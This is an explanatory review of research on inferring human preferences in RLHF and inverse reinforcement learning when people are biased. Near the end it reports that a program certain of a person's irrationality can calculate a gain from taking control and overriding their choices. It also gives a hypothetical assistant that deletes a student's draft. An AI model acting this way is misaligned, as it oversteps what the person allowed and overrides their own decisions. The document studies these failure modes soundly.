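The people in these experiments were all simulated and programmed to be irrational. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function, and inferring one from behavior requires assuming a bias model first. The results are therefore good evidence that missing a real bias can harm reward inference, but they aren't evidence about which biases real people have.

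### A different β for each answer

Most RLHF systems use one β for all comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead lower β for answers that look biased. Their method has four steps:

1. A person chooses between two responses to a prompt.
2. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
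3. A formula converts this estimate into a β between 0 and 1 for that comparison: β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))). Here, θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it.
4. A reward model learns from all the comparisons with their separate values of β, and a second language model then trains to earn high rewards.

In the larger of two tests, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a choice with a D of 0.3 had a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.5 had a β of 0.05. When β is close to zero, the reward model learns almost nothing from the comparison, so the method nearly discards suspicious answers rather than reversing them.

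Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to reveal biases. The BRU set has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and the conjunction fallacy. The CogBias set has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. BRU came with correct answers, and a language model picked the biased ones. For CogBias, a bias score supplied with the data determined both.

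The researchers simulated the preferences instead of collecting them from people, usually with three choices of the biased answer for every choice of the correct one. Using the same β for every comparison can't correct this bias. If three quarters of the choices favor the biased answer, its best-fitting reward is higher than the correct answer's by ln 3 ÷ β, so lowering β widens the gap. If each comparison has its own β, three biased choices with a β of 0.05 initially have about a sixth as much influence on the reward model as one correct choice with a β of 0.95.

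On 2,900 CogBias test questions, the original language model answered 42.4% correctly before any of this training. The results after training depended on the mix of simulated choices:

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as β = 1. On BRU, the adjusted model got 49.2% right, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed versions. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. Training on CogBias had no significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness.

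The judge has to assess the person's choice as well as the question. Someone with statistical training may answer the Linda problem correctly, and her answer is especially useful because the question misleads so many others. Accuracy fell to 9.4% when Horter and colleagues based β only on how likely a BRU question was to provoke a bias, but was 54.6% when they based it only on the chosen response.

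Success also depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 CogBias biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that poor judging did not make the results worse, but with accuracy at 1.8%, they could not have become much worse.

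The method also relied on the answer key before the final test. The CogBias judge got some biases backward, so the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find and reverse these errors. For the final test, they also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct choices from biased ones. These experiments are good evidence that a language model can filter out answers that a key already marks as biased. However, if the key were wrong and the judge made the same error, the test would count it as a success.

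Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that their method overrules them only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally, so the method's legitimacy depends on those experiments.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) build a supposed human bias into language model training. According to prospect theory, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to typical ones. Liu and colleagues argue that a model should learn from its possible outputs as people perceive them, so they changed standard training methods to imitate this distortion. Normally, a model trained on fresh samples of its own output beats one trained on a fixed set of examples. The change eliminated that gap in a test of following instructions. This result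 is useful for engineering but is weak evidence about human perception. It assumes that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of winning or losing money, and the change may work for other reasons.

### Learning the errors from data

Some recent methods try to estimate people's errors instead of relying on a list of biases. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each crowdworker a β, which is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who deliberately gives wrong answers. The algorithm estimates these values together with the rewards and needs no answer key, because reliable workers tend to agree. This reliance on agreement makes it unsuitable for correcting a bias that most workers share. If 80% commit the conjunction fallacy, the workers who avoid it will look unreliable.

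Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what a driver tends to overlook. In their model, paying attention to an object takes a little mental effort, so a sensible driver ignores objects that don't affect her plans. She may also overlook things out of habit, as someone who learned to drive in southern California may not think to look for ice. In a simulated town, a driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice crosses two patches of it and risks sliding into parked cars. An algorithm that didn't model attention could infer that she doesn't mind a crash. Banerjee and colleagues recovered such tendencies from the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers. Their estimates were less accurate for parked cars, which are so dangerous that even a driver inclined to ignore them usually pays attention. They also tested the method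 on real road scenes, again with simulated drivers.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons. For each question, a robot assigns a separate β to each feature of the options and sets β to zero for any feature it assumes the person will ignore.

Response times can provide information about preference strength without any theory of bias. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people answer faster when they have a strong preference. Because some people are always quick, the method compares each response time only with others from the same person. In tests with simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as the standard approach to reach the same performance.

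*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) goes further and trains a model to predict rewards directly from behavior, without specifying how people make decisions. But the training examples must pair behavior with known rewards, which researchers lack for real people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) questions the assumption that a person's way of choosing stays the same. For example, many players in the light game learn to maximize after hundreds of rounds, so an algorithm that treats their early choices as evidence of a permanent bias will misjudge the later ones.

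Some biases cannot be detected from choices alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly tries several options and learns which work best. Suppose she notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time will seem to her to work 70% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Biechy and colleagues prove that she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do work as often as hers seem to, so an algorithm that sees only the choices, and not the results, cannot tell the two users apart.

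One proposed test makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will eventually abandon it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, will keep choosing it. The proof requires the user to be very confident in the option beforehand. The test also can't detect the bias of a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure, because she will respond to the failures just as an unbiased user would.

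## When a preference learner treats sensible behavior as bias

A bias model helps a preference learner only if the person has the bias. If the label is false, the learner will "correct" a choice that was already right, and anyone who follows its advice will be worse off than without it.

### A promise that may fail

Suppose a program watches a woman take 10 now instead of 15 in four days. It arrives at its advice in five steps:

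1. Its task model treats the 15 as certain to arrive.
2. On that assumption, someone who doesn't mind waiting should choose the 15.
3. She chose the 10, so the program infers that she discounts hyperbolically with a k of more than 0.125, the value at which 15/(1 + 4k) equals 10.
4. Its programmers classified hyperbolic discounting as a bias, so the program gives delayed rewards full weight when it advises her.
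5. It tells her to wait, which it expects to make her better off by 5.

Suppose she took the 10 because promises of this kind often fail. If the risk follows Sozou's model with a mean hazard rate of 0.2 per day, the 15 has a 1/1.8, or 56%, chance of still being available after four days, so waiting would get her 8.3 on average, less than the 10 she took. The only mistake is in the first step, but that mistake makes the advice wrong.

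Watching her make more choices like this one won't reveal the mistake, because the program's estimate of k will settle near 0.2, and a trusting but impatient woman with that k would make the same choices.

Her later choices can separate the two explanations. Suppose she plans to take 15 on day 9 rather than 10 on day 5, and both rewards are still available on day 5. If she doubted the promise, five days without a loss have made her more confident, and she now values the 15 at 10.7. If she is impatient instead, she values it at 8.3. Under the Boltzmann model with a β of 1, she will keep to the plan 67% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second, so keeping it is about 4.2 times as likely if she doubted the promise. A program that began with even odds should raise the probability of doubt to 81% after one kept plan, and to 95% after a second one involving a new promise.

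Abandoning the plan would be weaker evidence of impatience, because someone who can't picture distant rewards clearly may also switch. Keeping the plan wouldn't prove that her doubts were justified. The program needs records of how often such promises fail to determine that. If the 15 was safe all along, the program can help her most by showing her those records.

### A pattern the program ignored

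Suppose a player in the light game notices that the lights repeat a sequence of seven reds and three greens, so she predicts every light correctly. Her choices are 70% red and 30% green, the same proportions as the lights. A program that records only how often she chooses each color labels this probability matching and recommends choosing red every time. If she follows the recommendation, her accuracy falls from 100% to 70%.

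The same advice would raise accuracy from 58% to 70% for a player who matches by guessing. Since it lowers the pattern finder's accuracy by 30 percentage points and raises the guesser's by only 12, it raises average accuracy only if fewer than 29% of apparent matchers have found the pattern.

This error is easier to avoid than the one about the promise, because the program could have compared her predictions with the lights. Someone who was just matching frequencies would have a 0.2% chance of getting ten in a row right. The program lost that information by recording only how often she made each prediction.

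### Any goal fits any behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even perfect knowledge of behavior isn't enough to separate what people want from how they err. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns R into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. An algorithm has to infer both from the behavior, p(R). They assume the algorithm is given what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation wouldn't help.

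Even then, every reward function R fits the observed behavior, because there is a planner that ignores R and always produces that behavior. Without other constraints, an algorithm also can't rule out a very bad outcome. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half of the largest possible loss.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that absurd explanations do very well. Three of them fit the woman who took the 10, or anyone else:

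| Planner | What she wants | Resulting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her behavior whatever she wants | Nothing | All choices are equally good |
| Always picks the best immediate action | To do exactly what she does | Never change anything |
| Always picks the worst immediate action | Not to do what she does | Always do something else |

Each of these explanations takes only a few more lines of code than a description of the behavior itself. Any explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter. A realistic one is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't help distinguish a person who pursues a goal well from one who pursues the opposite goal badly, since reversing both the planner and the reward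 function leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

The result about absurd explanations is a theorem that holds for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, though they give informal arguments for it. In practice, programmers limit a preference learner to a narrow family of planners, and a bias label is one way of choosing that family. The theorem implies that behavior alone can't confirm that they chose correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices *normative assumptions*, and suggest that people can often agree about one another's motives because they share many of these assumptions.

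In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win because her hand is so strong. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think she will probably lose because he is so confident. Her call fits both goals, though they are opposites. Knowing how she reached her decision would show which goal she had. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but interpreting that play requires assumptions too.

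### The gym again

In the gym example from Skalse and Abate, two women who wanted different things behaved identically, so an algorithm couldn't tell them apart even if it knew exactly how they discounted the future. Their behavior depended only on how much better joining seemed than not joining, and how much better exercising seemed than going home. With k = 1, many reward functions produce the same differences:

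| Later benefit of exercise | Reward while exercising | Reward for joining | Value of joining, in advance | Value of exercising, once a member | Value of exercising at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 12 | −7 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 30 | −16 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 14 |

With a β of 1, each of the three women joins 73% of the time and, once a member, exercises 27% of the time, though only two of them would benefit from exercising.

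The algorithm might tell the two women apart by observing them at a gym where the benefit takes one step longer to arrive. There, the woman who gains 30 would value exercising at −16 + 30/3 = −6 and almost never do it, while the woman who gains nothing would still exercise 27% of the time. This works only if the algorithm already has the value of k, since it would otherwise have to estimate k from the same visits.

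The ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found in nearly all environments arises whenever the adviser and the person discount the first step of delay differently. With k = 1, a one-step delay halves a reward's value for the person. If the adviser reduces it by any other proportion, some reward functions will fit her behavior equally well but lead to different advice. A program that only predicts her behavior in the same gym avoids this problem, but one that corrects her discounting doesn't, because it has to use a different discount function from hers.

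The right correction is also unclear. Besides naive and sophisticated planners, Skalse and Abate define a *resolute* planner, who sticks to whatever plan looked best at the start. In the original example, the resolute planner joins and exercises, the naive one joins and goes home, and the sophisticated one never joins. All three have the same rewards and discount function, so the rewards and discounting don't determine which planner is acting best.

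### Small errors in the task model

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong an algorithm's assumptions can be before it wrongly infers what a person wants. They study the three most common bias models: perfect choice, the Boltzmann model, and a related model in which people prefer varied behavior.

The Boltzmann model tolerates an error in β. If a person's true β is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, it will infer that the differences in value between her options are twice as large as they are, but it will still rank the options correctly. None of the three models tolerates an error in the discount rate or in the *transition function*, which specifies how likely each action is to lead to each result. For example, treating a promise with a 56% chance of success as certain is an error in the transition function.

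Even a small mistake about discounting or transitions can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, where they can be exact opposites. However small the mistake, there are goals for which the learned reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

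A small mistake can reverse a ranking when two options are nearly equal. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a vacation next year to a concert tonight. If she discounts by 5% a year, the vacation must be worth at least 5.3% more to her than the concert when it arrives. An algorithm that assumes a rate of 4% may infer that it is worth only 4.2% more. Anyone who then applies her true rate to this learned value will choose the concert for her. She loses very little, because she was almost indifferent, but the scale counts only the ranking, not the size of the loss.

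These worst-case results show that a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to produce a nearly correct answer, but they don't establish how often such a model will fail with real people. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that an algorithm can fail catastrophically when it is wrong about which options a person had.

### The student who worked late

A learner can also recognize that someone is biased but misidentify the bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. The student's mistake was the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An algorithm that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting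 might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by learning the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person moves around a grid, given the rewards on seven of its squares. They then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed moves. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it none, but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted its planning and the reward estimates together.

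They tested 12 types of simulated people, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and people who were too confident or not confident enough. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

| Method | Perfect planner | Naive hyperbolic discounter | Person who makes random mistakes | Average of all 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
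| Network that assumes perfect choices | 87.3 | 86.4 | 8.5 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes random mistakes | 73.9 | 74.4 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
| Network that learns the bias, with some rewards known | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Network that learns the bias, with no rewards known | 88.5 | 87.5 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect choices | 98.1 | 96.1 | 8.7 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming one. But with a perfect planner, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained with known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That conclusion is too pessimistic for the 12 types as a whole. The exact calculation did better than the network with people who never made random mistakes, but it failed so badly with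 some of the others that its average was much lower.

The results for the hyperbolic discounter are a reason not to add bias models for their own sake. The exact calculation did not model the discounting, yet it still recovered 96.1% of the reward. In these grids, a discounter's path often shows which places it values even when it gives in to temptation on the way.

Both learning methods assumed that a person plans the same way in every grid. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because real people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

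### Practicing on known goals

If researchers know what people want in some tasks, they can see how those people err and use that knowledge in other tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a model to predict rewards directly from behavior. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the model came close to the maximum score for every type of simulated person.

The method also worked with a simulated robot arm. In one test, the arm reached toward the place where an object should go but didn't pick anything up. A second program then used the inferred rewards to learn the whole task. It closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% when it had the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. In other tests, the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, and the model learned to allow for the error. Behavior can therefore be far from optimal and still reveal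 a goal, as long as the errors are regular and the training examples include them.

The method needs a lot of data for hard tasks. When picking up and placing an object, the second program closed 78% of the distance with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labeled situations each, but 2% with 80 tasks and 100 situations each. When examples were scarce, the model sometimes inferred rewards that the second program could earn without completing the task.

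A proof in the paper also shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the method's answer approaches the average reward function among people who behave the same way. If those people want different things, as the three gym members do, the average may suit none of them.

With real people, someone would also have to supply the "known" rewards. A psychologist might record that participants in a delay experiment want as much money as possible and that the later payment is certain. If the participants doubt that they will be paid, the training data will contain the same false label as the original research, and adding more data labeled this way will only strengthen the mistake.

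### Including what people believe

Another remedy is to model what people believe as well as what they want. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to people who compare clips of a machine's behavior. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An algorithm that assumes the car will drive perfectly will classify a preference for the long road as too cautious, but that preference is sensible if the car might swerve.

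Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the value of an action under perfect driving with its value under the driving that the person expects. They also calculate how much value the trained machine can lose when that expectation is wrong. In a simple setting without random errors, if the person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 10.

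In a simulated grid with cliffs, training usually worked best with comparisons based on accurate expectations of how the machine would move. When it moved at random half of the time, comparisons that allowed for this led to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for comparisons that assumed perfect control. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, comparisons that assumed perfect control did better.

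They also tested whether beliefs affect real people's comparisons. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw neither video. All then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = .015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered only 138 of the original 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. This is modest evidence that beliefs change what people say they prefer, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can recover those beliefs from the comparisons.

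An algorithm that has to estimate people's beliefs can get them wrong, and collecting more comparisons won't necessarily help. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study an algorithm that learns rewards from comparisons while estimating facts it can't observe, such as a user's goals or state of mind. Their limit on its error has one part that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and another, due to a wrong model of the hidden facts, that more comparisons don't reduce. Similarly, a thousand more choices between 10 now and 15 later would give the program a more precise estimate of k, but it would still treat the promise as certain.

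### Leaving room for "no bias"

If a program gives a sensible explanation zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule updates it by multiplication. Even a small starting probability avoids this. If the program starts with a 5% probability that the woman doubts the promise, three kept plans will raise it to 80%.

Such uncertainty won't always change the advice. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to two possibilities: the 15 is certain, or it has only a 56% chance of arriving. Waiting is then worth 11.7 on average, which is still more than 10. The program should recommend taking the 10 only if it puts the probability that the promise is risky above 75%. If it could first find out which kind of promise this is, the woman would get 12.5 on average. Checking is therefore worth up to 0.8 to her, but a program that is certain of the bias label would assign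 it no value.

That certainty becomes more dangerous when a program can act on a person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a program is designed to serve someone's preferences and treats it as certain that the person isn't fully rational, it can calculate a higher expected reward from taking control. That calculation depends on having the right reward function, so a false bias label would lead the program to override good decisions for the person's supposed benefit.

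The best evidence for starting from "no bias" comes from Shah and colleagues. Without known rewards, their network scored 86.4% on average when it was first trained to imitate a perfect planner, and 2.6% when it was not. It needed some initial basis for treating people as pursuing their goals rather than avoiding them. Starting from a perfect planner helped less with people who were far from perfect. For naive hyperbolic discounters who also made random mistakes, the network scored 75.8%, compared with 98.5% for the version trained on known rewards.

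### Asking the person

We can ask someone why she took the 10, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply accepting people's judgments of their own rationality. Those judgments vary between cultures and can change with the order of the questions or after someone hears an argument. People also tend to overlook their own biases.

These objections apply mainly to questions such as "Was that choice a mistake?" Questions about facts are easier to answer and check. The woman can say whether she expects the 15 to arrive, and the program can compare her answer with what happened to earlier promises. The player in the light game can predict the next ten lights. If she gets them all right, her explanation is correct even if she can't describe the pattern well.

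Dandekar and colleagues' study offers some evidence that such questions work. After the videos, they asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn. A language model rated how safe the car sounded in each answer, and its ratings were lower for people who had seen the crash. The question's wording may have encouraged participants to mention what they had just watched, but their answers still contained information about their beliefs that wasn't in their choices.

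Dandekar and colleagues also suggest correcting false beliefs by showing people how the machine currently behaves. They warn that developers could use the same technique to manipulate people by hiding the machine's failures, and recommend showing a representative sample of its behavior.

### Mistaking real errors for preferences

A program that never corrects anyone would also do harm. It would treat the lost sleep as what the student wanted, and let someone who trusts a safe promise end up with 10 when she could have had 15. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean a person wanted to fail.

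The costs of correcting and not correcting depend on the case:

| What is really happening | Result if the program corrects her | Result if it leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| She is impatient, and the 15 is certain | 15 | 10 |
| She rightly doubts that the 15 will arrive | 8.3 on average | 10 |
| She matches by guessing | 70% correct | 58% correct |
| She has found the pattern | 70% correct | 100% correct |

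Leaving people alone is not always the cautious choice. With the promise, a missed correction does three times as much harm as a false one, though in the light game a false correction does two and a half times as much harm as a missed one. In Shah and colleagues' grids, the network recovered only 8.5% of the available reward when it treated a person's random mistakes as deliberate choices. Assuming random mistakes in someone who made none did far less damage.
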